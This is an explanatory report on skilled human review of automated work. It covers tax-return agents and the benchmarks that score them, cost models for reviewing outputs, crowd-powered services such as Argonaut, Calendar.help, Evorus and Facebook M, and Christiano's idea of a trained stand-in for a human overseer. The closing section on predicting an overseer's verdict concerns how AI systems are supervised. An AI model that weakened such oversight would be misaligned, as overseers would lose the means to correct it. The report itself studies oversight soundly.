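# Skilled human reviewers checking automated tax and other professional work

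## What reviewers do for an automated agent, and how the work adds up

In human review of automated work, software drafts a professional document and a skilled reviewer checks the draft before anyone relies on it. The software, called the agent or bot, might fill in a tax return, write up an audit paper or answer a client's letter. The reviewer may correct or approve the draft, or answer questions that come up while the agent works.

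Tax preparation is a good example of this arrangement because a return has a right answer to the dollar and the use of agents has spread quickly. CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* reported an Adobe poll in which 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 returns, up from 11% a year earlier. Presumably many of them had nobody to check the result, and a former Treasury official said in the article that taxpayers alone are responsible for mistakes. Accounting firms have a professional review the agent's work. Thomson Reuters' *AI-native tax preparation*, a page from a company that sells such software, describes preparers checking finished drafts instead of assembling returns line by line. A later section covers one attempt at this, the Tax AI pilot at Crete's accounting firms.

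The problem is the volume of returns to review. A firm can draft another thousand returns with some extra computing, but an accountant would need about twelve working weeks to read them at half an hour each.

### One return, from the folder to the filing

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) splits tax filing into three jobs: collecting the documents, entering their contents into tax software, and calculating the return from those entries. Suppose an agent does the last two for a client who sends in her papers for tax year 2024. Her two W-2s, the forms on which employers report wages, show $32,456 and $15,444. Her bank statement lists $1,222 of interest and a $1,212 penalty for withdrawing savings early. She describes herself as head of household, a filing status for unmarried people who keep a home for a child or other dependant, which gives her a standard deduction of $21,900.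 The client is fictitious, but the amounts and the two mistakes the agent will make come from the paper's examples, which are for different test returns.

The reviewer first checks a value. She adds up the wages on the two W-2s, compares the total with the agent's wages line of $47,900, and moves on. Some products try to shorten this step. The vendor Instead (2026) describes a file that reaches the reviewer with source citations in place and the software's findings sorted by severity.

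A reviewer can easily check an entry against its source document, but can check a calculated line only against the tax rules. The IRS keeps no tax engine that anyone could compare a draft with. In *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025) call this the oracle problem, the software testers' term for having no correct output to compare a program's output with. They get around it by comparing taxpayers with one another. If two people differ only in that one is blind, the blind person should not owe more. Such comparisons need no answer key or reviewer, but the simple ones miss many errors. A program that wrongly taxed all income at 12% would charge $2,400 on $20,000 instead of the $2,168 the brackets give, yet it would pass the test that a higher income never means a lower tax. Catching this error takes another test, of how fast the tax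 rises with income.

The agent has written $10 on the interest line because it subtracted the penalty from the interest, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in one of the benchmark runs. The reviewer's second act is to correct this. She enters $1,222 on the interest line and puts the $1,212 penalty on Schedule 1, the sheet for adjustments to income. Adjusted gross income is $47,910 either way, so a reviewer who read only the bottom of the form would have missed the error. The reviewer also corrects the tax. The agent applied bracket percentages to taxable income of $26,010 and got $2,790, but the IRS instructions require anyone with taxable income under $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792.

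The third thing the reviewer does is answer questions that the agent cannot settle from the folder. Here, head-of-household status depends on where the client's son lived for most of the year, and none of the papers show it. A well-built agent stops and asks, and the reviewer phones the client before answering. If the boy lived with his father, she files as single, her standard deduction drops to $14,600, and her tax before any credits rises by about $975, nearly five hundred times the effect of the table correction.

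Once the reviewer approves the return, the firm files it. Whoever signs it must also meet legal requirements, discussed later. A sensible firm also keeps the trace, which is the stored record of the case, including the source documents, the agent's draft and the reviewer's changes.

### Right on the lines, wrong on the return

Suppose a return has sixty fields and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of an error-free return is 0.97^60, or about 16%, so about 84 of every 100 returns would need at least one correction. For 90% of returns to be fully correct, the agent would need about 99.8% accuracy on each field.

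Real errors are not independent, and TaxCalcBench gives some idea of how far off the assumption of independence is. Column Tax, a tax software company, released the benchmark in July 2025. Its tax analysts wrote 51 fairly simple, made-up federal returns for tax year 2024 by hand, and its conventional tax engine verified them. Each model received every input it needed, as if document collection and data entry were complete, and had to produce the main tax form, Form 1040, line by line. A return passed only if every scored line matched to the dollar.

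Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four models, got 32.35% of returns and 80.91% of lines right. Allowing an error of up to $5 a line raised the share of correct returns to 51.96%, mostly because the tax-table mistake no longer counted as an error. The models were also inconsistent. Each one tried every return four times, and the share it got right on every attempt kept falling as the number of attempts rose.

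If errors were independent, getting 81% of lines right would leave about 1.4% of returns fully correct, even assuming only twenty scored lines per return. The actual share was above 32%. Errors cluster because some returns are simple enough to be entirely correct, while in others one early mistake makes later lines wrong. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash filled in the form for the health-insurance credit incorrectly, and the return was wrong from line 17 on. The sixty-field calculation therefore overstates how many returns contain errors at a given field accuracy, although the gap between field accuracy and return accuracy is real. Clustering makes the reviewer's job somewhat easier, because she needs to find the first wrong value and software can recompute the values that depend on it.

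The 2025 scores are out of date. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on the benchmark's returns for tax year 2025, a newer set, so the results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier scores. GPT-6 got 38% of returns right when it calculated them directly. With web search, it got 66% of returns and 88.6% of individual cells right. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well, with 40% of returns right directly and 64% with search. The researchers then had the models write programs to compute the forms, as tax-software companies do. They ran each program on a separate set of worked returns and had the model rewrite any functions whose results differed from the expected values. GPT-6's repaired program got every test return right. Claude Opus 5.5's program got 85% right after the same procedure and 95% after a simpler debugging loop. The paper gives the number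 of returns as 51, but the percentages imply 50 for the direct answers and 40 for the programs, so the 66% and 100% scores are less comparable than they appear.

If that result holds up, a program can do the arithmetic, and a few people can check the program once for everybody. Reviewers would still have to check the entries on every return, look for missing facts, and check that the right rule was chosen.

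DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University, comes closer to that remaining work. A simulated taxpayer supplies some facts only in reply to a specific question, so an agent that never asks gets the return wrong. Among nine models tested on 55 returns, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best field accuracy, 91.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of returns with every scored field right, 64.0%. Fable 5.1 reached the right final result on 81.8% of returns, so a fair number of its returns had the right final result despite a wrong field, as with the fictitious client's interest.

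Corporate tax work has the same gap between partial-credit and all-or-nothing scores. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) has 193 research questions. Tax professionals wrote a checklist for each one, and an AI model marks the answers. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 77.64% when answers can earn partial credit, but it scores 49.22% when an answer has to pass every check on its list.

All of these scores depend on an answer key, and answer keys have errors too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) corrected one rule, for a line that should never go below zero, in the reference program for 300 tax problems, and 27 of the reference answers changed. Han and colleagues compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's cell calculations with the reference versions and found seven that differed. The model was wrong in six of them, but in the seventh the reference gave widowed taxpayers a $400,000 amount where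 the tax instructions specify $200,000. A firm that scores its agent against its reviewers' corrections has the same problem, because those corrections can also be wrong.

### Hours of review, and the errors that remain

A firm can use its reviewers in three ways. Under full review, they see every output before anyone uses it. Under sampling, they see a random share. Under escalation, they see the cases that a rule or the agent itself flags, such as the question about the client's son, which the agent escalated.

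The costs follow from a few quantities. Let *N* be the number of outputs in a season and *e* the share of them that are wrong before review, counting whole returns and not fields. Let *f* be the review rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer sees, and *t* the hours that one review takes. The catch rate *c* is the share of errors in reviewed outputs that the reviewer finds and corrects. The reviewers then work

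*N · f · t* hours.

There are *N · e* wrong outputs. A random sample contains a share *f* of them, and the reviewers fix a share *c* of what they see, so the residual error, meaning the errors that remain after review, is

*N · e · (1 − f · c)*.

Escalation changes one term. A good rule sends reviewers a share *r* of the wrong outputs that is much larger than the share *f* of all outputs it sends. The residual error becomes

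*N · e · (1 − r · c)*.

In a random sample, *r* equals *f*, and an escalation rule is more useful the larger the gap between them. As an illustration, suppose that 10% of 100,000 returns are wrong, the catch rate is 80%, and each review takes half an hour.

| Policy | Reviewer hours | Wrong returns left | Hours per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 50,000 | 2,000 | 6.25 |
| Random 20% | 10,000 | 8,400 | 6.25 |
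| Escalated 20%, with *r* = 70% | 10,000 | 4,400 | 1.8 |

Full review takes about 25 people a year and still leaves 2,000 wrong returns, because no reviewer catches every error. Reviewing a random sample takes as many hours per error removed as full review, but removes fewer errors. With the same 10,000 hours as the random sample, escalation removes three and a half times as many errors. Of the 4,400 errors that remain, the escalation rule never sent 3,000 to a reviewer, and reviewers missed the other 1,400.

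Reading the other 80,000 returns as well would take the firm a further 40,000 hours and remove 2,400 errors, or nearly 17 hours per error. Whether the firm should do so depends on what a wrong return costs and whether a better rule is available, which the section on how much review to buy discusses.

Every line of the table grows in proportion to *N*, so doubling the number of returns doubles both the hours and the leftover errors. If a better agent halves *e*, the leftover errors also halve without adding review hours, but reviewers find fewer errors per hour. Once only 1% of returns are wrong, full review takes 62.5 hours for every error it removes. Reviewing every return then starts to look hard to justify, even though each remaining error is as bad as before for the person whose return contains it.

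The formulas are crude. They give a $2 error the same weight as a $975 one. They also ignore the direction of an error, although *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) notes that reporting too much income means overpaying, while reporting too little can bring penalties and interest. They assume that reviewers never change a correct figure to a wrong one. They also leave out the time spent answering the agent's questions. If the agent asks about one return in twenty and each answer takes ten minutes, that adds about 830 hours for 100,000 returns, and this too grows with volume.

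Both *t* and *c* also depend on what the reviewer has on the screen. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers court cases where a creditor stands to win because the defendant never replied. Reviewers with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers without one, and between 24% and 34% faster depending on the legal requirement they were checking.

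Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, works through the same quantities for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. States are trying out a second review of cases by experienced staff before benefits are paid. A statistical model can rank cases by their risk of error, but the reviewer still has to search each one. The simulation assumes that the reviewer spends ten minutes on each part of a case and has a 50% chance of correcting any error in it. A language model could also read the file and flag a specific discrepancy, such as wages that do not match the pay stub. The reviewer is then assumed to spend five minutes on each flag and to have an 80% chance of correcting the error if it is real. Under these assumptions, risk ranking alone costs about seven times as much as risk ranking with flags.

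The advantage persisted when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that a real system catches 80% of the errors visible in a file, as the simulated flags do. The paper is clearer about a limit on *r* that no improvement in the model would remove. If an applicant has a job and never mentions it, the file contains nothing to flag. A risk score might still single out the household because similar households have had errors before, but a reviewer could find the error only by asking the applicant.

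### Measuring errors and removing them

SNAP agencies also review cases to measure errors. Every month each state draws a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information. The results feed into the state's payment error rate, the dollars overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. From October 2027 a state with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits itself. The audits change nothing for households outside the sample. Checks before payment, by contrast, are meant to remove errors, and they can be quick. In one state, experienced caseworkers who looked only at income needed less than five minutes a case.

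The two jobs grow differently. Suppose that reviewers check *n* outputs, drawn at random, and find no error. How high could the true error rate *p* still be? The chance that one random output is correct is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are correct is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

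Take natural logarithms of both sides. The right side becomes almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. That leaves *n · p* ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred checks that find no errors put the error rate below about 1%, and a thousand put it below 0.3%. These bounds don't depend on *N*, the number of returns the agent produced. At half an hour each, 300 checks take 150 hours, whereas full review takes 5,000 hours for ten thousand returns and five million hours for ten million. Likewise, if 10% of a random thousand returns are wrong, the true rate is within about two percentage points of 10%, however many returns the agent produced.

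The bound also limits what can be concluded from a perfect score. GPT-6's program made no errors on what seem to have been 40 returns. Those returns were not a random sample of real filings, but even if they had been, the true error rate could be as high as 7%.

The rarer the errors, the larger *n* has to be. Hippocratic AI's agents phone patients and fill in health forms from the conversation. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's own error rates for its full system on real conversations, which are 0.5% for filling in forms and 0.01% for medications. A few thousand random checks would estimate the form-filling rate well enough, but showing that the medication rate is no higher than 0.01% takes about 30,000 checks without a single error. Checking a fixed percentage of calls doesn't adjust for this difference. If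 a firm checked 2% of a million calls, it would make 20,000 checks, several times what the form-filling rate needs but too few for the medication rate.

A measured error rate depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they catch 80%, a sample of 300 returns with no errors found supports an upper bound of 1.25% rather than 1%, because some of the returns they passed may have been wrong. This is one reason SNAP's auditors go back and interview people, while the checks before payment take minutes. The sample also has to be random. If an escalation rule works, the cases it selects will overstate the overall error rate and the remaining cases will understate it.

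A measured error rate applies only to the agent and mix of cases that produced it, so a new model or tax law calls for a new sample. An average can also hide a high error rate on one kind of return. On TaxLab, Claude Opus 5.5's error rate for the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its overall average. To put a 1% bound on the error rate for that deduction, a firm needs reviewers to check 300 returns that claim it and find no errors. It needs another 300 error-free returns for each other kind of return it wants to vouch for separately.

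## Crowd-powered services of the 2010s: Argonaut, Calendar.help and Evorus

Companies and research groups paired software with paid reviewers years before any language model could draft a tax return. Their software was weak, so people did most of the work at first, and the groups planned to automate more of it as records of the human work accumulated. Many projects hired through crowdsourcing platforms, websites where people sign up for small paid jobs. The typical job was a microtask, a task that takes seconds and needs little training, such as naming the object in a photo. A project could check the answers by sending the same photo to several workers and taking the majority answer.

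That check works badly for a whole document. Two people who type up the same restaurant menu will punctuate it differently even if both are right, and paying three people to each do an hour's work is expensive. Argonaut, Calendar.help and Evorus were attempts to get longer or less predictable work out of such workers, and the papers on them report how much human effort it took.

### Argonaut: a hierarchy of reviewers

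*Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that had run in industry for almost three years. It mainly turned the price lists of small businesses, such as restaurants and yoga studios, into structured data. Software crawled a business's website, or took a file from the owner, and tried to extract the sections, items and prices. This draft then went to a Data Entry Specialist, the lowest rank of worker, who only had to mark it as good if it was right, but might spend hours typing in the menu if the extraction had failed. A Reviewer might then check the specialist's version, and a more senior Reviewer might check it again.

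Workers put more than half a million hours into about 1.3 million tasks, or roughly 23 minutes per task. The crowd numbered about 300 people, and at times almost 1,000. About 78% were specialists, 12% were Reviewers and 10% were top-tier Reviewers, who mostly checked other Reviewers' work.

New specialists spent several days studying a guide to the menu format and had to pass a quiz. For the next four weeks, reviewers checked all the specialists' work, editing it, leaving comments, or sending it back to be fixed. After that, specialists whose work improved got fewer reviews.

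The system ranked workers on quality and speed, and used a weighted average of the two to help decide whom to promote or demote. It measured quality by the 75th percentile of errors in each worker's recent tasks, the level that a quarter of those tasks exceeded, so frequent careless work affected the figure much more than one terrible menu. The scores also capped weekly hours at 45 for the best 10% of workers and 10 for the worst. Specialists earned a fixed rate per task and Reviewers earned an hourly wage, so Reviewers lost no money by writing careful feedback.

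The hierarchy took the company's own staff out of routine checking. At the start, one employee reviewed the work of about 20 contractors. As the best contractors became Reviewers, the employee reviewed only them, and eventually the top Reviewer became a Manager who trained and advised the rest. The Manager sent 5 to 10 emails a day about problems in people's work and answered another 10 to 20. The crowd still worked more hours as the number of menus grew. The budget allowed an average of 1.56 workers per task, which meant 56 reviews for every 100 menus in addition to the initial work.

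### Choosing which menus to check

To decide which menus to review, the team built TaskGrader, a statistical model that predicted the share of lines a Reviewer would change in each finished menu. The inputs included how long the specialist had taken, how much of the software's draft she had altered, spelling mistakes, implausibly high prices, and her record on earlier tasks. The team trained and tested the model on about 60,000 menus that Reviewers had spot-checked over a year. Every few hours, the system reset the cut-off for review using several thousand recent predictions. If the budget allowed reviews of 40% of menus, it set the cut-off so that 40% of those predictions were above it.

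This is escalation, so training a new version on the menus that TaskGrader picked would have meant using the kind of biased sample described in the previous section. The team therefore kept part of the budget for random checks and used only those menus for training. With a 30% budget, for example, TaskGrader would pick 25% of the menus and another 5% would be picked at random.

Haas and colleagues reported what percentage more errors this method found at each budget than random spot checks would have. The table converts their percentages into errors found, on a scale where one review of every menu would find 100.

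| Reviews per 100 menus | Errors found by random checks | Errors found with TaskGrader | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 44 | 118% |
| 40 | 40 | 61 | 53.6% |
| 60 | 60 | 81 | 35.3% |
| 80 | 80 | 97 | 21.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 116 | 16.2% |

The last figure is above 100 because TaskGrader could send a menu for a second review, which sometimes found errors the first had missed.

With 20 reviews, TaskGrader found more than twice as many errors as random checks. The previous section's illustration assumed that a rule sending a fifth of returns to reviewers could reach 70% of the wrong ones. That looks optimistic beside TaskGrader's 44%, although the 44% counts changed lines rather than wrong documents. Nearly all of TaskGrader's advantage came from the first 20 reviews. Each further 20 found between 16 and 20 more errors, no more than random checks would have found. That makes sense if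 the worst menus are easy to recognise and the rest look much alike. Reviewers changed fewer than 2.5% of the lines in 62% of the menus.

In *Argonaut*, facts about the task predicted errors better than facts about the worker. Adam Marcus, a co-author, suggested a reason in a 2015 blog post also titled *Argonaut*. Half the workers had been there for more than two and a half years, and the best had become reviewers. Among people who had proved themselves over years, the difficulty of the menu mattered more than who typed it. This is encouraging for a firm where a single agent drafts every return, because only the cases differ.

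All of these figures count a changed line as a corrected error. Two of the paper's authors tested that assumption on 71 menus in which the first review had changed more than 5% of the output. They compared the versions before and after review without knowing which was which. They preferred the reviewed version in 51 cases, saw no difference in 13, and preferred the original in 7. So about one in ten of these heavier reviews made the menu worse, which the formulas in the previous section don't account for.

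Haas and colleagues didn't measure what share of errors reviewers caught, but their data on second reviews suggest that first reviewers missed a fair amount. From 39,180 menus that were reviewed twice, they picked out the fifth that the first reviewer had changed most and the fifth that the second had changed most. Only about 25% of the menus in one group were also in the other, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Second reviewers were mostly finding errors in menus that the first reviewer had not corrected heavily, so a first review that changed little was weak evidence that a menu was correct. The team wondered whether the senior reviewers were better at spotting difficult errors, or whether a reviewer's attention fades during a long sitting.

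To automate more of the work, Argonaut retrained its extraction software on the finished menus, which were in the same format as the software's drafts. Better drafts would leave the specialists less to correct. The Tax AI pilot at Crete's accounting firms later learned from corrections in a similar way. Haas and colleagues give no figures for the human work this saved at Argonaut. They report that at least one worker still looked at every menu, because the software's output wasn't reliable enough to use unchecked.

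### Calendar.help: one email through three tiers

*Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes a Microsoft Research assistant that schedules meetings by email. The system breaks each case into small steps and gives a person the whole case only when those steps fail, whereas Argonaut's workers each took a whole menu.

Suppose Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting next week and copies in the assistant, Cal. Software in the first tier first tries to work out from the email's header and other clues whether it concerns a new meeting or an existing one. If it can't, a worker in the second tier gets the question as a microtask, reads the message and picks one of the listed answers. Further small steps establish who should attend, how long the meeting should last and when it could be. Cal then emails Alice some times when Bob is free. She replies that Wednesday at nine works,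 a worker matches her reply to one of those times, and Cal sends the invitation.

If none of the times suit Alice, the structured steps can't resolve the request, so the system sends it to the third tier as a macrotask. A worker with scheduling experience sees all the messages so far, the details collected in the earlier steps and an anonymised version of Bob's calendar, and decides what to do next. A worker in the second tier can also escalate a request by clicking an "I can't answer" button. In the studies, the same people worked in both tiers for an hourly wage, but took their tasks from separate queues.

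The main field study of Calendar.help ran from April to August 2016 inside a large technology company. Its 178 participants made 1,894 requests, of which 1,626 (86%, although the paper prints 82%) ended in a meeting. Seven workers staffed the service. They and the software completed 39% of requests within the first two tiers, while the other 61% needed a macrotask at some point. Cranshaw and colleagues don't say how many requests the software handled without human help, but it was probably very few, since these early versions used little machine learning.

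Requests that never reached the third tier took an average of 2.6 minutes of human work, compared with 19.3 minutes for those that did, including 15.9 minutes on the macrotask itself. The efficiency of the structured steps explains only part of that difference, because the awkward requests end up in the third tier.

The average for the two groups, weighted by their shares, is about 12.8 minutes of human time per request. Macrotasks account for roughly three quarters of that, so automating every microtask would have removed only about a quarter of the human time. One user estimated that Cal saved three to five minutes per meeting. If that was typical, the service used more human time than it saved, although its workers' time may well have cost less than its users' time.

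The larger savings therefore had to come from keeping requests out of the third tier, and the team searched the records of past cases for ways to do that. It noticed, for example, that workers on macrotasks kept emailing invitees to ask for a phone number, so it designed a structured step that asked for it. Requests then no longer needed a macrotask just to get a phone number. In the first trial, in April 2015, experts handled every request from start to finish out of a shared inbox. Sixteen months later, 39% of requests needed no macrotask, up from zero, but someone had to spot each pattern and build a step for it.

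The causes of the remaining escalations, which sometimes overlapped, suggested what to automate next. In 32% of them an attendee had sent several replies or an unexpected one, in 27% the attendees couldn't agree on a time, and in 26% an attendee hadn't answered. For the last group, the team planned a second automatic reminder. If nobody replied to that either, the system would warn the organiser and then cancel the meeting, since 14% of all requests never got a response.

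### Yes/no checks that double as training data

The workers' answers to microtasks could also train software to do those microtasks. The team trained a simple model to match an invitee's reply to the times on offer by deciding separately for each time whether the invitee had accepted it. The model judged 87.8% of individual times correctly but got every time right in only 73.2% of replies. Accuracy on individual lines and on whole tax returns differs in the same way. Cranshaw and colleagues imagined a better version that would act when its confidence was high and pass the other replies to a worker.

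Reading the original request was harder. Simple rules found the right duration in 62% of 994 requests and the right meeting time in only 39%, partly because a long email thread can mention several times unrelated to the meeting. These guesses were far too inaccurate to act on directly, so the team had the software show a worker the times it had found in the email, and she only had to mark which were right.

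Confirming a suggested time is usually quicker than searching the email thread for one, although the paper gives no timings. It also produces training data, because the system stores each accepted or rejected suggestion with the email it came from. A later model can learn from these examples which phrases refer to the meeting. As the model improves, the worker has fewer wrong suggestions to reject, until the team trusts the model to handle the clearest cases alone.

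The weak point is that a worker may accept a wrong suggestion out of habit. The mistake then goes into both the calendar and the training data, and the next model may learn to repeat it. Automation bias is psychologists' term for accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and a later section covers how often skilled reviewers do this.

Cranshaw and colleagues had not yet deployed the reply-matching model or the new reminders when they wrote, so the 39% came from structured steps with very little machine learning. They were also unsure whether full automation was desirable. During a routine exchange, one of the people behind Cal had told a user about a typo in her email signature, which no microtask would have asked them to do.

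### Evorus: chatbots that compete for votes

Open conversation, unlike scheduling, has no limited set of steps. *InstructableCrowd* (Huang, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) describes Chorus, an earlier assistant that used crowd workers to chat with people. A group of workers joined each conversation, proposed replies and voted on one another's, and the system rewarded useful contributions. Its drawbacks were cost and delay.

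Evorus, built at Carnegie Mellon University, was an attempt to automate Chorus gradually. Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018) point out that a project that collects conversations until it has enough to train a replacement for the workers must pay for human work, perhaps for years, before it can test anything, because the replacement is no use until it can take over completely. In Evorus, chatbots join the conversation alongside the workers and propose replies. Even a bot that is wrong most of the time can contribute, because usually only the workers see its bad replies.

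An upvote counts as 1 and a downvote as −0.5, and workers automatically upvote their own proposals. Evorus sends a worker's reply to the user as soon as

upvotes − 0.5 × downvotes ≥ 0.4 × active workers.

A conversation can have up to five workers. With five, the approval threshold is 2, so a worker's reply needs one vote besides her own. A vote against it reduces two upvotes to 1.5, and the reply then needs a third. With one or two workers, the threshold is below 1, so the proposer's own vote is enough. Workers made about 22% of their proposals with fewer than three of them present, so nobody else had to approve those replies. Once a reply is sent, the competing ones disappear from the workers' screens because the conversation has moved on.

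Evorus calls a bot more often if workers have accepted its replies. For each new message from the user, it scores every bot by multiplying two numbers. The first is the bot's general acceptance rate,

(accepted replies + 24.9) / (user messages since the bot joined + 83).

The constants start every new bot at 0.3 and keep a few early votes from changing its rate much. If workers accept 40 of the bot's replies over the first 100 user messages, its rate rises to 0.35, and if they accept only 10, it falls to 0.19. The second number measures how closely the new message resembles those that the bot has answered successfully. A weather bot can therefore rank first when someone asks about rain, even if it is useless in most conversations. A developer can supply a few sample questions to get a new bot started.

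Evorus calls the highest-scoring bot and a random lower-ranked one. Without the random call, a bot that started badly could never improve its rate.

One of the bots compared the user's message with 3,814 earlier ones, mostly from the Chorus deployment, found the two stored replies whose original questions were closest in meaning, and proposed one of them at random. A second bot did not use the conversation at all and offered stock phrases, such as a request for more details.

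### Learning to vote

Evorus could also cast votes automatically. Huang and colleagues trained a "vote bot" on past Chorus messages, 1,682 that workers had approved and 674 that had received at least one downvote and never reached the user. In tests, workers had approved 74% of the messages that the bot would have upvoted, barely better than the 71% it would have scored by upvoting everything. The bot also recognised only 13% of the bad messages, so the team never let it downvote. Restricting it to high-confidence votes raised the 74% to 82%, but it then missed a quarter of the good messages.

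To decide how confident the vote bot should be, the team worked out what a vote was worth in the reward points that Evorus pays its workers. A correct vote saves the 600 points that a worker would have earned for it. A wrong vote tips a bad reply over the threshold about 69% of the time, and Evorus then pays about 1,285 points on average to the workers who proposed or supported that reply. A wrong vote therefore costs 0.69 × 1,285, or roughly 889 points. If *p* is the chance that the vote is right, voting saves money when

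600*p* > 889(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 60%. The team's own estimate, from the vote bot's error rates at different settings, put the best threshold at 0.65, and it chose 0.7 to be a little safer.

This calculation ignores the person who receives the bad reply. That may be acceptable for small talk, but a tax firm would have to include what a wrong return costs the client. If a wrong approval costs a hundred times what a correct one saves, automatic approval is worthwhile only when it is more than 99% likely to be correct. As a further safeguard in the first trial, a message needed at least one human upvote. The vote bot also voted only on workers' proposals, so no chatbot's reply could go out on the vote bot's approval alone. A later section, on training a substitute for the human overseer, covers attempts to predict a reviewer's verdict more reliably.

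### What five months of Evorus achieved

The public trial of Evorus began in March 2017, and the published results run to mid-September. They cover 80 users and 281 conversations, including 129 for which the team switched off all automation as a baseline. In the first phase, with 113 conversations, chatbots supplied 12.4% of the replies that users saw, or about two per conversation. Each reply received an average of 1.06 human upvotes, 13.8% fewer than the 1.23 in the all-human phase. The cost per reply fell by about a third, from 21.1 to 14.2 cents.

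The phases are hard to compare because they took place in different months and users could ask about anything. Huang and colleagues also don't explain why the cost fell by so much more than the number of human votes. Automation probably caused some of the drop, but it would be unwise to expect every such system to cut costs by a third.

The approval rates show a problem with using votes to measure quality. Workers accepted 72% of one another's proposals and 31% to 42% of the chatbots'. In the first phase, the most successful chatbot offered stock phrases regardless of the conversation. Bland replies are rarely wrong, and at that stage a bot's reply needed only one vote. When the team raised the requirement to two votes, the bot that reused old replies had the highest approval rate among the general chatbots.

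In the second phase, which had 39 conversations, Evorus called two bots every ten seconds instead of one every thirty. The bots' share of the replies rose only slightly, to 13.3%, perhaps because of the stricter voting rule. Workers also had to vote more, casting 1.90 upvotes per reply, well above the number in the all-human phase. Huang and colleagues treated the second phase as an experiment in choosing bots and did not claim any savings from it.

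The Evorus team concluded that automation hadn't made the conversations worse, but the evidence for this is thin. Paid raters scored 54 conversations with automated replies and 46 without on a five-point scale. Satisfaction was slightly higher with automation, at 3.57 against 3.47, but clarity fell from 4.04 to 3.74 and responsiveness from 3.88 to 3.52. In the second phase, Evorus used automation in a random half of the conversations and asked users how satisfied they were. The automated conversations scored 4.5 and the others 4.0, but these scores came from only four and nine users. Occasionally a silly reply got through, and the workers had to explain to the user where it had come from.

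### Why Facebook M stalled

Facebook, with far more money, tested a similar assistant called M from 2015 until January 2018. M answered requests by text message. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* (2018), software proposed a reply to each message, and a contractor reviewed it, then sent it if it made sense or wrote a better one if it didn't. Both actions gave the software feedback, much as the answers to Calendar.help's microtasks did. M could book restaurants and flights and argue with a user's cable company.

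In November 2015 David Marcus, the head of Facebook Messenger, thought M had a good chance of scaling. Fortune (2015) doubted it, because the service relied on hired customer-service staff and Messenger had 700 million users. More than two years later the contractors were still answering requests around the clock. According to The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018), the test had reached only about 2,000 people.

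It is unclear how much of the work M's software did. BuzzFeed News describes a contractor checking every reply. Big Medium, summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, says people stepped in only when the algorithms couldn't work out what the user wanted. Facebook wouldn't say how many workers M had. When it closed M, it told reporters it had learned a lot about what people expected of an assistant, but gave no reason for the closure.

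The most likely explanation is that people could ask M for anything. Calendar.help's team could find patterns in its escalated cases because they were all about meetings and the same few problems recurred. A user of M might want a flight or, in one case, parrots for a rival newsroom. Cranshaw and colleagues had expected their approach to struggle with a general-purpose assistant, and Huang and colleagues noted that a replacement would need a large amount of data for each subject. Facebook seems to have found this too. *Should I make a chatbot or a better FAQ?* (Leek, 2016) discusses an article about Facebook's chatbot service, presumably M. The company first thought tens of thousands of examples would be enough to replace a human, and later put the number in the millions or more.

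The chat record may also have been poor training data. When a contractor spent half an hour on the phone with a cable company, the messages to the user would show the request and the outcome but little of the call itself. A menu or a meeting time, by contrast, contains most of what the software has to produce.

Better drafts would have shortened each check, but they would not have solved the problem of scale as long as contractors had to check every reply. If each of Messenger's 700 million users had made one request a month, and each request had taken only the 2.6 minutes of Calendar.help's easiest cases, Facebook would have needed about 30 million hours of work a month, or around 190,000 full-time staff. To avoid that, it had to stop reviewing some kinds of request altogether, which required good evidence that the software could handle them alone.

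Facebook may also have closed M less because of the technology than because of its other troubles. BuzzFeed News pointed to its problems with fake news and violent content. Facebook was adding 4,000 content moderators at the time and said it would offer M's contractors new roles.

Part of M survived in the version that Facebook released to all American Messenger users in April 2017. Opus Research (2017) lists its six functions as suggesting stickers, making payments, sharing a location, coordinating plans, starting a poll and hailing a ride. These functions follow fixed patterns, so they are fairly easy to automate. They also need no contractor, because the software only makes suggestions in the chat and the user can ignore a bad one.

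## Training a substitute for the human overseer

A service like Facebook M can grow only if it sends most of its outputs without a person reading them first. One way to do this is to train a model on reviewers' past judgments and use it in their place, as Evorus did on a small scale with its vote bot. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a general version in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an Arbital essay on supervising systems that make too many decisions for anyone to check.

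In his proposal, the system predicts before each act what its overseer, the person whose approval counts, would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction. In a small random share of cases, it also asks her. Her answer may come too late to affect that decision, but it shows whether the prediction was right and gives the system another example to learn from. The loop is called "counterfactual" because most of the consultations that guide the system never happen.

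Suppose an agent makes a million small decisions in a tax season, such as whether a payment counts as a business expense, and consults an accountant on one in a thousand. At ten minutes each, her answers to about 1,000 questions would take 167 hours, compared with 167,000 hours for all million. Christiano's example uses a 0.001% probability of consulting the human, which would leave her ten questions.

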